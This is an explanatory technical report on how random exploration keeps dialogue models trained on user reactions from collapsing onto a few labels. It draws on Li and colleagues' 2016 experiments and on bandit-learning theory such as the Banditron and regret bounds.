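# How exploration keeps a dialogue model from narrowing to a few answers while it learns from its users

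## Learning from reactions to one's own answers

A dialogue model is a program that replies to what people write to it. Its developers usually train it before release on a fixed collection of questions paired with right answers. They can also continue training it after release on its users' reactions. A user asks a question, the model answers, the user replies "yes, that's right" or "no", and the developers adjust the model accordingly. These reactions are appealing as extra training material because users bring up topics and wordings that the prepared collection lacked.

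Users react only to the answers they receive. Once a model stops giving some answer, no reaction can show when that answer would have been right, and the model can settle on a few answers whatever people ask. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the model occasionally gives an answer other than the one it rates highest. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a question-answering model from scratch on reactions to its own answers. They varied how often it answered at random, how many dialogues it held between updates, and how it used each reaction.

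### One question, two kinds of feedback

For example, a model might read a three-sentence story in which Mary enters the hallway, John heads for the bathroom, and Mary then walks into the kitchen. The model must then say where Mary is now, choosing from six places.

In supervised learning, the training example contains the answer, "kitchen". Since Mary can be in only one place, the example also shows that the other five places are wrong, whatever the model would have answered.

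Under bandit feedback, the model has to answer first, and the reaction applies only to that answer. If the model answers "playground" and gets a "no", five places remain possible. If it answers "kitchen" and gets a "yes", the reaction carries as much information as the supervised example. *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification* (2021) states formally that with more than two possible answers, a mistake does not identify the right one. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler who pulls one arm doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

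In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) prove how many examples are enough for a learner to reach a chosen accuracy. When the learner sees every right answer to each training question, that number grows only with the logarithm of k, the count of possible answers. When it sees only whether its own answer was right, their bound has an extra factor of k, because a uniformly random guess tests any particular answer once in k tries. That factor is six for six places and thousands for a list of thousands of film titles. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so a better learner might need fewer.

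Bandit feedback is sometimes more informative than examples of right answers, because many questions have several right answers and an example that shows one leaves the others in doubt. Hanneke and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. In one version, answer 1 is right for every question, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the other, 2 and 3 are right for every question and 1 never is. By trying answer 1 once, the learner finds out which version it is in, and it can then be right every time by repeating a single answer. If it sees only a teacher's right answers, and the teacher never shows 1, it cannot find out. Bandit feedback has this advantage because the learner can choose which answer to test, and a model that always gives the answer it rates highest does not use that freedom.

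### The loop

The model chooses each answer from a set of possible answers, called labels. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing a label given the dialogue so far. The reward is a score for the chosen answer, here 1 or 0. The greedy choice is the label the model rates highest. The exploration rate, ε (epsilon), is the probability that the model gives a uniformly random label instead of its greedy choice. The batch size is the number of dialogues that one fixed version of the model conducts before its developers update it.

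Training on users' reactions then runs in a circle:

1. A user asks a question.
2. The model scores its labels and gives one of them, usually the greedy choice.
3. The user reacts, and the system stores the question, the answer and the reaction.
4. Once a batch is complete, the developers update the model on the stored dialogues.
5. They put the updated model in front of users, and its answers to their next questions make up the next batch.

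With six labels and an ε of 0.2, the model gives its greedy choice about 83 percent of the time, counting the random draws that land on it, and each other label about 3 percent of the time. The code that Li and colleagues published on GitHub uses an exploration rate of 0.2 by default and collects 32 dialogues at a time. A separate setting, also 32 by default, determines how many examples go into each training step.

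When a model learns from users' reactions to its answers, those answers determine its later training data, unlike in ordinary supervised training, where the data stay the same whatever the model does. If the model answers "kitchen" to all 32 questions in a batch, the developers get 32 judgments on "kitchen" and none on "bathroom". *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018) describes such a learner as one that "drives its own data generation process".

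Theorists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Federated Contextual Bandit Algorithms* (2023) defines each interaction as a context, an action and a reward for that action, with no signal about the actions not taken. Here the story and the question form the context, and the label is the action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes contextual bandits from reinforcement learning in general by the condition that the action does not influence which situation comes next. Unlike a chess move, which changes the board, an answer about Mary does not change the next question on the list, so it can affect the future only through the training data. Online advertising has the same structure, with the web page as context, the advertisement as action and a click as reward.

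Li and colleagues call their setting "closest to standard contextual bandits", except that the reward is binary. That exception seems minor, since many bandit problems have rewards of 0 and 1. A bigger difference, which *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) points out, is that each action in a general contextual bandit has its own payoff, whereas a classification problem has one right label per example. A click on one advertisement reveals nothing about the others, but a reward for "kitchen" rules out the other five places. Questions about the Mary stories have a single right answer, but many questions about films do not.

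### The test bed of 2016

Experiments on the loop need a user who reacts thousands of times and always by the same rules, so Li and colleagues built a simulator. A scripted teacher asks a question from an existing dataset, the model answers, and the script reacts. (In later experiments paid workers took over the teacher's part.)

The easier questions come from bAbI, a set of twenty toy tasks from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). The stories in these tasks come from a simulation in which characters walk around and handle objects, as in a text adventure game. Li and colleagues used the simplest task, in which one sentence of the story contains the answer and the rest are irrelevant. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four characters and six places. The network reaches 100 percent accuracy here when trained on the correct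 answers, so its failures under bandit feedback are not due to the difficulty of the questions.

The harder questions are about films, and the same network gets only 80 percent of them right with supervised training. Li and colleagues call this dataset WikiMovies and describe it as roughly 100,000 questions over 75,000 entities, such as titles, people and genres. The entity count matches the older film dataset in *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Dodge, Gane and colleagues, 2015). *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name WikiMovies, but its version has about 43,000 entities. Dodge and colleagues made their questions by turning human-written ones into templates, so that "What movies did Michael J Fox star in?" became a pattern for any actor. When asked about Darren McGavin,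 the model has three right answers to choose from.

The teacher's script goes back to Weston's *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016), which has ten versions of it. In seven of them, the question about Mary plays out like this:

| Task | After "kitchen" | After a wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reaction: the data show an expert's right answers | Does not occur |
| 2 | Praise and a reward | "No, that's incorrect" |
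| 3 | Praise and a reward | The right answer, in words |
| 4 | Praise and a reward | A hint, such as "No, they are downstairs" |
| 5 | Praise and a reward | The sentence of the story that supports the right answer |
| 6 | Praise, with a reward half the time | The right answer, in words |
| 7 | Praise, never a reward | The right answer, in words |

Task 8 mixes Tasks 1 and 2, and in Tasks 9 and 10 the learner asks for help after a mistake.

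Li and colleagues concentrate on Task 6, which imitates a person who rewards only some good answers. A zero in this task can mean either that the answer was wrong or that the reward is missing. A zero follows every wrong answer and half of the right ones, so if the model is right with probability p, the share of zeros that follow a right answer is p / (2 − p). This share grows as the model improves, which makes a zero weaker evidence of a mistake. It is one in eleven for a model that guesses among six places and 82 percent for a model that is right nine times in ten.

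Task 6 is a bandit problem only for a learner that uses the rewards alone. After a wrong answer, the teacher also gives the right one. Weston writes of the same corrections in Task 3 that a learner that can use them effectively gets as much supervision as one that watches an expert. Li and colleagues tested two methods that learn from the reward and one, forward prediction, that learns to predict the teacher's words.

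### How the network picks a label

All the methods train the same sort of model, a memory network. It converts the question into a vector (a list of numbers), compares that vector with each sentence of the story or each relevant fact in a film database, and adds in the material that matches best. After a few rounds of this it holds a vector u. Every label i has a vector yᵢ of its own, and the label's score is the dot product u·yᵢ, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

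pᵢ = exp(u·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·yⱼ)

If "kitchen" scores 2 and the other five places score 0, "kitchen" gets a probability of about 60 percent and the others 8 percent each. A model that chooses greedily answers "kitchen" every time, regardless of those proportions. The probabilities add up to one, so a training step that raises the probability of one label lowers the combined probability of the others.

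The number of candidate labels depends on the dataset. For the stories, Weston used the answers that occur in the training set, and for the film questions, words retrieved from the film database. A single film question may therefore have far fewer than 75,000 candidate labels, which affects how often a random pick can succeed.

### From a fixed record to the model's own answers

Weston's experiments already had the questions, the teacher and the memory network, but a fixed rule, not the learner, gave the answers. The rule had access to the right answers and produced all the dialogues before training began. Weston set it to be right 50, 10 or 1 percent of the time and to spread its wrong answers evenly. The learner then studied the finished dialogues, including the teacher's reactions to the rule's answers. Weston says explicitly that this is not reinforcement learning.

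Such a record can contain too few right answers, which lowers the learner's accuracy. On the stories of Task 6, a learner that trained only on the rewarded answers scored 98 percent with the rule that was right half the time, 81 percent with the rule that was right 10 percent of the time, and 59 percent with the rule that was right 1 percent of the time. But the learner cannot make the record narrower. If, early in training, it comes to prefer "kitchen" for every question, the record still holds the same "bathroom" and "hallway" answers with the same reactions, and the next pass through it works against that preference.

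Forward prediction also benefited from the even spread of wrong answers. In a side experiment on Task 2, Weston skewed the 50 percent rule so that half of its wrong answers, or about a quarter of all answers, were "bathroom". Forward prediction's accuracy fell from 93 percent to 68 percent. That skew was moderate and constant, but a model that collects its own data can make a skew worse with each round.

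Li and colleagues dropped the fixed rule. Their network starts from random weights, its own answers form the first batch, and each update changes the answers in the next one. When this goes well, it works better than learning from a fixed record, because a better model earns more rewards and so has more right answers to learn from. Weston's procedure amounts to a single round of this process. But nothing outside the model now keeps the answers varied. Li and colleagues note that even before training, random weights don't guarantee the balanced labels that Weston's rule produces by construction.

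## How imitating rewarded answers gets a model stuck

The simplest method that Li and colleagues tested is reward-based imitation, or RBI. After each batch, the system keeps only the dialogues in which the model's answer earned a reward and trains the model to give those answers again. Weston had used the same method on his fixed records.

RBI has the same training loss as supervised learning, called cross-entropy. For a single example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's answer. It is zero when the model is certain of that answer and grows as the probability shrinks. Over a batch of dialogues, RBI minimizes

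−Σₜ rₜ log p(aₜ | xₜ)

where xₜ is a question with its story, aₜ is the answer that the model gave, and rₜ is the reward, 1 or 0. A reward of 0 removes the dialogue from the sum, so a wrong answer has no effect on the model, not even to make that answer less likely. In supervised learning every question contributes a term.

RBI trains only on correct answers, because the simulated teacher rewards no others. Yet Li and colleagues found that RBI "can get stuck predicting a subset of labels and fail" when the model made a single pass over each batch and never answered at random. Missing rewards don't explain this failure, because random answers were also important in Tasks 3 and 4, where the teacher rewards every right answer.

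### A model that always answers "kitchen"

Li and colleagues do not trace the failure step by step, so here is a small example. Suppose six places are each the right answer to a sixth of the questions, and the teacher rewards every right answer. The model currently rates "kitchen" highest for every question.

The model gets 100 of 600 questions right. RBI discards the other 500 dialogues and trains on the 100 correct ones, which all have the answer "kitchen". A model that answers "kitchen" regardless of the question fits these examples perfectly, so the update makes "kitchen" more likely for every question. The same thing happens on the next 600 questions. Collecting more dialogues does not help, since 6,000 questions would only produce 1,000 examples with the answer "kitchen".

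Suppose the score of "kitchen" starts 2 points above the others, as in the earlier softmax example. The table shows what happens as training increases that lead. The two loss columns give averages per example.

| Lead of "kitchen" | Probability of "kitchen" | Loss on RBI's training examples | Loss on all questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.52 | 2.18 | 17% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.09 | 3.42 | 17% |
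| 6 | 99% | 0.01 | 5.01 | 17% |

The training loss falls to zero while accuracy stays the same. The loss on all questions more than doubles, because the model becomes more certain of an answer that is wrong five times in six. A model that spread its probability evenly over the six places would have a loss of 1.79. The developers could calculate the loss on all questions only if they knew the right answers, but they can still notice the problem because the model keeps earning rewards on only one question in six (or one in twelve in Task 6).

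A model can also get stuck on several labels. If it still answers with three of the six places, it earns rewards for all three and can learn to tell them apart. Its accuracy can then rise to 50 percent before it levels off, so the early part of the run looks like normal learning.

Learning is harder to start in the real experiment than in the example. Li and colleagues' untrained network has close to 0 percent accuracy, which suggests that it chooses among more labels than the six places. If the label it scores highest is never right, it earns no rewards and RBI has nothing to train on.

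In bandit research, data have deficient support when some actions never occur in them. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) tests several learners on such data, using three classification datasets with bandit feedback. A learner that did no exploring of its own had the highest error on all three.

### How a preference spreads to other questions

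The model in the example preferred "kitchen" from the start. To see how a model with more varied answers could end up there, we can start with a learner that cannot generalize, a table that holds separate scores for every question. If its top score for the question about Mary belongs to "playground", it answers "playground", gets a zero, and changes nothing, so it will give the same answer whenever the question returns. If its top score happens to belong to the right answer, the reward reinforces that answer. The table's accuracy therefore stays at roughly that of a random guess, but its answers to different questions remain as varied as they were at the start.

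A neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so a reward on one question changes its answers to others. Suppose an untrained network ignores the stories and answers "kitchen" to 240 of 600 questions and each of the other five places to 72. A sixth of the answers naming each place are right by luck. RBI then has 100 training examples, of which 40 have the answer "kitchen" and 12 have each of the other places. "Kitchen" is the right answer to only 17 percent of the questions, but it makes up 40 percent of the training set, the same as its share of the model's answers.

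If the network learned only how common each label is in these examples, it would give "kitchen" a probability of 40 percent on every question. With greedy choice, it would then answer "kitchen" every time, and the next batch would contain no other label.

However, the same 100 examples also show how the right answer depends on the story. A network that learns this quickly will start to answer "bathroom" when that is correct, and earn rewards for it. Whether the model collapses therefore depends on which it learns faster, the frequencies of the labels or their connection to the stories. This would explain why Li and colleagues write only that RBI "can" fail. It also fits their explanation of why RBI needed no random answers when each batch was as large as the whole dataset. They believe the first batch contained enough different rewarded answers.

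*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses the effect of shared parameters in almost the same setting, with several questions, several answers, and a reward of 1 only for the answer that matches the question. The learner makes the same update as RBI, raising the log-probability of a rewarded answer and changing nothing after a reward of 0. But it samples answers according to their probabilities, whereas RBI gives the top-rated one. The questions share only a bias for each answer, a number added to that answer's score whatever the question.

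With two questions and two answers, they could work out the course of training exactly. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the model answers questions 1 and 2 correctly. Then J₂ changes at the rate

2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The positive term comes from rewards on question 2, and the negative term from rewards on question 1, which shift the shared bias toward the answer that is wrong for question 2. If the model is right half the time on question 1 and 10 percent of the time on question 2, the rate is 0.016 − 0.0225, which is negative. The model gets worse at question 2 while it improves at question 1, and it makes real progress on question 2 only once it has nearly mastered question 1.

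Schaul and colleagues then removed the possible causes one at a time. The long stalls disappeared when each question had its own network. They also disappeared when the questions shared a network but the learner answered uniformly at random, or trained on the right answers. So the stalls require both shared parameters and training data from the learner's own choices.

These stalls end eventually, because a learner that samples its answers always has some chance of giving the right one. With eight questions and eight answers, the model typically learned a few questions together and then the rest one by one, with each pause much longer than the one before. In the paper's equations, the model learns a question at a rate proportional to its probability of answering correctly. A greedy choice can reduce that probability to zero, which suggests that RBI can get stuck permanently where a sampling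 learner would only pause for a long time.

### Whether greedy choice alone is to blame

A model that never explores can get stuck on a worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a numerical version of a standard example from bandit theory. One slot machine always pays 1/2. Another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. A greedy learner tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better machine pays nothing on its only trial, so its average is 0 while the other's is 1/2, and the learner never plays the better machine again.

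Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback. If the learner saw both machines' payouts every round, the better machine's average would soon recover and the same greedy rule would work.

More trials at the start may reduce the risk of getting stuck only slowly. The better machine is certain to lose if all its first trials pay nothing, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. But it can also lose if its first trials pay slightly less than its average. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that when two options are close in quality, the probability of permanent failure is at least of the order of 1/√N after N initial trials of each. Four times as many trials only halve this bound. The bound falls much faster if the options differ clearly.

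Even if users each try several things in a row, they may not explore enough to keep the better option in use. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies people who each make several choices between two options, see everyone's earlier results, and care only about their own success. One of its motivating cases is people who repeatedly prompt an AI system. Each person has a reason to explore a little, but for any fixed number of choices per person, the group still has a positive probability of abandoning the better option for good.

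In all these examples, a learner can't infer anything about one option from the payouts of the other. But when a question has a right answer, ruling out "playground" implies that some other answer is right. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, determined when such knowledge is enough to keep a greedy learner from getting stuck. Their learner starts with a list of possible worlds, each specifying the average reward of every option. At each step it finds the world that best fits all the rewards so far, including zeros, and picks the best option in that world.

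They call an inferior option self-identifiable if knowing its average reward is enough to prove it inferior, because some other option is better in every world on the list where it has that average. They prove that greedy learning succeeds if and only if every inferior option is self-identifiable. Success means that the average loss per round, compared with always choosing the best option, goes to zero whatever data the learner starts with. If an inferior option is not self-identifiable, there is a "decoy", a possible world in which that option has the same average reward but is the best one. The learner can come to believe it is in the decoy world and then play only that option, so it never sees evidence against the belief.

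In the slot machine example, an average of 1/2 from the first machine is compatible with a decoy, a world in which the second machine pays only 1/4 on average. If the learner knew that the two averages add up to 1.25, it could work out from the first machine alone that the second pays 3/4, and greedy play would succeed.

For questions, an "option" is a whole policy, and the learner can see the policy's average reward on each question separately. Applying the theorem to tasks with one right answer is this report's inference, not a result of Slivkins and colleagues. Suppose the learner knows that each question has one label that earns 1 and that all others earn 0. A policy that is wrong about some question earns an average of 0 on it. The learner can then conclude that another label earns 1 on that question, so the policy cannot be the best. These tasks therefore have no decoys, and by the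 theorem greedy learning succeeds. The argument also works for Task 6, where the right label earns 1/2 on average and a wrong one still earns 0, but the learner needs more repetitions because a right answer gets five zeros in a row about 3 percent of the time.

A learner that uses the table with separate scores for every question can cross out each answer that earns a zero. If rewards are reliable, it answers "playground", crosses it out, tries another place the next time the question comes up, and finds the right one after at most five mistakes. It always chooses an answer with the highest score. RBI, with the same table and the same greedy choice, repeats "playground" forever. The two learners differ only in what they do with zeros, so RBI fails partly because it discards them.

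Slivkins and colleagues prove more broadly that when every inferior option is self-identifiable, any learner succeeds as long as it stops choosing an option once the data show that option to be inferior. RBI does not meet even this mild condition, because no number of rewards of zero will make it drop an answer.

The theorem describes an idealized learner, which has a finite list of possible worlds that includes the true one and always finds the best fit among them. A neural network takes small training steps and may not find the best fit. The main version of the theorem also assumes a single best option, although according to the paper it extends to ties, which matters for film questions with several right answers. The guarantee of success applies only in the long run. For 1,000 equally common questions with six labels, the bound on total loss contains a factor of 36 billion, whereas the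 table that crosses out wrong answers makes at most 5,000 mistakes. The theorem's result about failure shows only that failure has some positive probability, which may be very small.

Experiments also suggest that greedy learners can do well if they use their mistakes. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, turned 525 classification datasets into bandit problems by hiding the outcome of every label except the chosen one. Their greedy learner predicts the outcome of each label from everything it has observed, including wrong answers. It came a close second to a method that favours options whose value is still uncertain. On the 330 datasets not used to choose settings, that method's significant wins over the greedy learner outnumbered its significant losses by only seven. The greedy learner failed badly on some datasets. Bietti and colleagues suggest that it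 did well elsewhere because varied inputs led it to try different labels without deliberate exploration.

This supports the inference about zeros but does not test it directly, because they did not run a version that discarded the wrong answers. Their learner also has separate weights for each label, so unlike in the memory network, rewarding one label does not lower the scores of the others.

A learner can also stay stuck even when it counts the zeros. Suppose it keeps one average score per label across all questions, with untried labels at 0. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average for "kitchen" settles at 1/6, which is still higher than any untried label, so the learner stays with "kitchen". If right answers score 0 and wrong ones −1, the average drops to −5/6 and the learner switches to another label. Yet Bietti and colleagues found that the 1-and-0 scoring was significantly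 better for their greedy learner on 136 datasets and significantly worse on 42. Scoring that makes a learner abandon labels quickly may get it out of a collapse, but it is not better in general.

### What counts as label collapse

A model has label collapse when it gives only a few of its labels, whatever people ask. Accuracy alone does not reveal this. A model that guesses at random among the six places is right 17 percent of the time, just like the model that always answers "kitchen". But the guessing model earns rewards for all six places, so its next training set contains examples of each, and RBI can improve it. And if "kitchen" were the right answer to 90 percent of the questions, the model that always answers "kitchen" would be 90 percent accurate despite its collapse.

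A better test is to count how often the model gives each answer across many questions and compare that with how often it should. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. A model that knows where Mary is should have low entropy on that question, but low entropy in its answers to many different questions taken together is a warning sign. The frozen table of scores has stopped learning, but by this test it has not collapsed, because it still uses all six places.

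Label collapse differs from forgetting, which happens when training on new material overwrites what a network learned from older material. Developers who still have the old examples can mix them back into the training. A model in label collapse may never have learned when to answer "bathroom", and its records lack the examples that would teach it because it never gave that answer. Both problems can occur together if a model learned all six places before release and then trained only on rewarded "kitchen" answers. It could forget the other five and then collect no data to relearn them.

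Language models can also get worse when they train on text written by other models or by their own earlier versions. Rare content disappears and errors build up from one generation to the next. In RBI, the model also trains on its own output, but a teacher checks every answer, so no errors get into the training set. In the kitchen example, all 100 training examples are true. However, the check cannot add right answers that the model never gave.

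## Random answers: how they prevent collapse and how many are needed

Li and colleagues had the model answer at random some of the time to supply right answers that RBI would otherwise never receive. Under their rule, ε-greedy choice, the model replaces its greedy choice with a random label with probability ε, the exploration rate. The random label can also be the greedy choice, so with K labels the greedy choice has a probability of 1 − ε + ε/K and every other label has a probability of ε/K. The teacher reacts to a random answer as it does to any other, and RBI trains on the answer if it earns a reward.

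### What random answers add to the training set

In the earlier example, the model answers "kitchen" to every question, and each of six places is right for a sixth of the questions. With an ε of 0.1, it instead answers "kitchen" to about 917 of 1,000 questions and each of the other places to about 17. A sixth of the answers naming each place are right, so RBI gets about 153 examples of "kitchen" and 3 of each other place. Random answers change which labels the rewarded examples contain, but the total stays at about 167, because answers that ignore the story are right one time in six however the model spreads them.

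| ε | Share of "kitchen" in the rewarded examples | Share of each other place | Examples of other places per 1,000 questions | Lowest loss without using the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.7% | 14 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 3.3% | 28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 8.3% | 69 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 139 | 1.79 |

The last column shows why a few examples can matter. Without exploration, a model can fit its training set perfectly while ignoring the story, so training doesn't correct it. At an ε of 0.1, such a model has an average loss of at least 0.42, which it reaches by giving "kitchen" a probability of 92 percent and each other place 1.7 percent. It can reduce the loss further only by learning which stories go with which places.

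However, questions the model gets wrong have little weight in this training set. A question enters the set with a probability of 92 percent if the greedy choice is right, but only 1.7 percent if it is wrong, because a random draw must then pick the right place. A question the model answers correctly therefore counts 55 times as much as one it gets wrong. At an ε of 0.5, the ratio is 7. Any ε above zero eventually produces a correct example for every question, so ε mainly affects how long the model needs to learn from these examples.

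Once the model has learned when to answer "bathroom", its greedy choices also earn rewards for that label, so it no longer depends on random draws for it. The labels it hasn't learned then make up a smaller share of the training set. Suppose the model answers correctly for five places and never chooses "playground" except at random. At an ε of 0.1, it earns about 767 rewards per 1,000 questions, and still only 3 of them are for "playground". Those 3 are 0.4 percent of the examples, down from 1.7 percent at the start. The last label could therefore take longest to appear, although a model that already reads the stories well may need fewer examples of it.

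Small batches make the process uneven. With the published code's default settings (batches of 32 dialogues and an ε of 0.2), the collapsed model receives an average of 0.9 rewards per batch for naming places other than "kitchen". About 41 percent of batches contain no such reward. In Task 6, where the teacher withholds half of the rewards, that rises to 64 percent.

### How much exploration RBI used in 2016

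Li and colleagues trained RBI at several exploration rates on both the stories and the film questions. They plotted test accuracy after each pass through the training questions and concluded that random exploration improves RBI.

On the stories of Task 6, a model that answered at random at least 20 percent of the time (an ε of 0.2 or more) did better after several passes than learners trained on most of Weston's three fixed records. Two of those records led to accuracies of 81 percent or less, which implies that the model exceeded 81 percent. This suggests that an ε of 0.2 is enough, though a lower rate might reach the same accuracy more slowly.

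For the films, they give no accuracies by exploration rate in the text. They chose an ε of 0.5 to compare RBI with the other two methods, so half of the answers in that comparison were drawn at random. They found that REINFORCE, which samples its answers from the model's own probabilities, performed about as well as RBI "with optimal ε". It is easy to find the best rate in a simulator by trying several, but the developers of a public chatbot would have to try them on their users.

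The chance that a random answer to a film question is right depends on the pool it is drawn from, which the paper does not specify. At an ε of 0.5, one pass through 100,000 questions, each with a single right answer, would produce 50,000 random answers. If the pool contained all 75,000 entities, fewer than one of these would be right on average. If it contained only 100 candidates for each question, including the right one, about 500 would be right. An exploration rate for a long list of labels is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the pool.

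A model that already works reasonably well may not need random answers. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues started with a model that answered 47.8 percent of human-written film questions correctly. They collected scripted reactions to 10,000 more of its answers, varying the rate of random answers from 0 to 1, and continued training with both RBI and forward prediction. Accuracy rose to between 49 and 50 percent at every rate, even when all the new answers were random. Li and colleagues think the rate hardly mattered because forward prediction also learns from reactions to wrong answers. The training set also still included the 11,000 earlier examples, so a narrow new batch could not remove any labels from it.

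### A rate derived from the number of labels

Theorists have worked out exploration rates for learners whose only feedback is whether each answer was right or wrong. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) introduced the Banditron, which chooses answers by the same ε-greedy rule but learns from them differently.

The Banditron adapts an older algorithm, the Perceptron, which keeps a list of weights for each label and is given the right label after every question. When the Perceptron makes a mistake, it adds the question's vector to the weights of the right label and subtracts it from the weights of the label it chose. When it is right, it changes nothing. A learner cannot make this update under bandit feedback, because after a mistake it isn't told which label was right.

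The Banditron's update is correct on average. After every question, it subtracts the question's vector from the weights of its greedy choice, even if it gave a different label. If the label it gave was right, it also divides the vector by the probability it had of giving that label and adds the result to that label's weights.

Suppose the greedy choice is "playground", the right answer is "kitchen", and ε is 0.1. The learner picks "kitchen" with probability 1/60, and when it does, it adds 60 times the vector to the weights of "kitchen". On average it adds the vector once, as the Perceptron does. If the greedy choice is already right, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. Dividing by this probability therefore removes the imbalance in RBI, where questions the model already gets right count 55 times as much as the others. Unlike RBI, the Banditron can also lower the score of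 a wrong answer after a reward of zero.

But these rare, large updates make learning erratic, and they get larger as ε shrinks. Over n questions, random answers cause up to εn mistakes, while the erratic updates cause a number of mistakes that grows like √(Kn/ε). The two are equal when ε³ = K/n, which gives a rate of

ε = (K/n)^(1/3)

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves a bound for the Banditron at this rate when n is at least 8K. The expected number of mistakes exceeds a measure of how badly the best fixed set of weights does by at most a term that grows like K^(1/3) n^(2/3). The table gives the rate and the size of that term, leaving out constants that depend on the data.

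| Labels | Questions | Exploration rate | Size of the term for extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 180 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 840 |
| 100 | 600,000 | 0.06 | 33,000 |
| 75,000 | 600,000 | 0.50 | 300,000 |

The last row is for six passes through the film questions with every entity as a possible answer. It is exactly at the limit of n = 8K, where the bound allows 300,000 extra mistakes in 600,000 answers and so guarantees little. Lowering the rate to 0.1 with this many possible answers would take 75 million questions. With 100 candidates per question, a rate of 0.06 is enough.

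In experiments, the best rates were lower than those Li and colleagues used. Kakade and colleagues ran the Banditron on three datasets at a wide range of rates and averaged ten runs for each. The best rate was 0.014 on a million artificial documents with nine classes, 0.006 on a version in which 5 percent of the labels were wrong, and 0.05 on 673,768 news articles with four classes. The formula gives about 0.02 for all three, so it predicts only the order of magnitude. Rates below or above the best one increased the error.

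Even at its best exploration rate, the Banditron erred on 16.3 percent of the news articles, compared with 5.3 percent for the Perceptron, which received the right labels. Random answers can account for less than 4 points of that gap, and the rest comes from slower learning. On the artificial documents with wrong labels, the Banditron hardly improved during the first 10,000 examples and then improved quickly.

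These rates don't apply directly to RBI. The Banditron uses a linear model, corrects for how rarely it gives each answer, and learns from its mistakes. RBI doesn't make that correction or learn from its mistakes. The Banditron's datasets were also much larger than the 1,000 stories used for RBI. RBI plausibly needs more random answers for these reasons, but the 2016 experiments don't separate their effects.

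### How much worse bandit feedback has to be

Kakade and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could reduce the growth in extra mistakes from n^(2/3) to √n in general. *Efficient Online Bandit Multiclass Learning with Õ(√T) Regret* (2017) gave one that does. *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification* presents another, Gappletron, whose extra mistakes under bandit feedback grow at most like K√n for K labels and n questions. For six labels and 10,000 questions, that is 600, compared with 840 for the Banditron. For 75,000 labels and 600,000 questions, it is about 58 million, far more than the number of questions, so the bound guarantees nothing.

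How strongly the extra mistakes have to depend on K was unclear, since a question with one right answer has more structure than a general bandit problem. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, found that it depends on how many rules the learner has to choose among. A rule here is a complete assignment of labels to questions. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule in a set of N. They proved that the lowest regret any learner can guarantee grows, up to logarithmic factors, like the smaller of

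N + √n  and  √(Kn log N)

If N is less than about √(Kn), the first expression applies, and it grows with n at the same rate under bandit feedback as it does for a learner that sees every right answer. With more rules, the second expression applies, and bandit feedback makes it larger by a factor of about √K, which is roughly 2.4 for six labels and 270 for 75,000.

A neural network can represent an enormous number of rules. Even a table that assigns one of six labels to each of 1,000 questions can represent 6 to the power of 1,000 rules. By this count, dialogue models fall into the case that needs more answers. They may need fewer in practice, because the lower bound describes the hardest problems of a given size, and questions about stories have regularities that a network can use. The algorithm behind the first expression is not a practical substitute for ε-greedy choice, and Erez and colleagues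 list computationally efficient versions as an open problem.

Random answers are unnecessary in one idealized case, when some rule in the set is never wrong. The learner can then give the answer that most of the remaining rules support and, after each mistake, discard the rules that supported the wrong answer. Kakade and colleagues show that this learner makes at most K ln N mistakes without ever answering at random. Like the table that crosses out wrong answers, it depends on the zeros that RBI throws away.

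### What exploration costs users

A model that explores has two accuracies. Its test accuracy measures how often its greedy choice is right. Its served accuracy measures how often the answers it actually gives are right, including the random ones. If the test accuracy is a, the served accuracy is

(1 − ε)a + ε/K

With six labels, a perfect model serves the right answer only 58 percent of the time at an ε of 0.5 and 83 percent of the time at an ε of 0.2. With thousands of labels, a random answer is almost never right, so a perfect model's served accuracy is close to 1 − ε.

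Li and colleagues report test accuracies, which must exclude the random answers. Forward prediction reached 99 percent on the stories at an ε of 0.5, but a model that chose randomly among six labels half the time could answer at most 58 percent correctly. The curves therefore show how exploration affects the finished model, but not how many wrong answers it gave during training.

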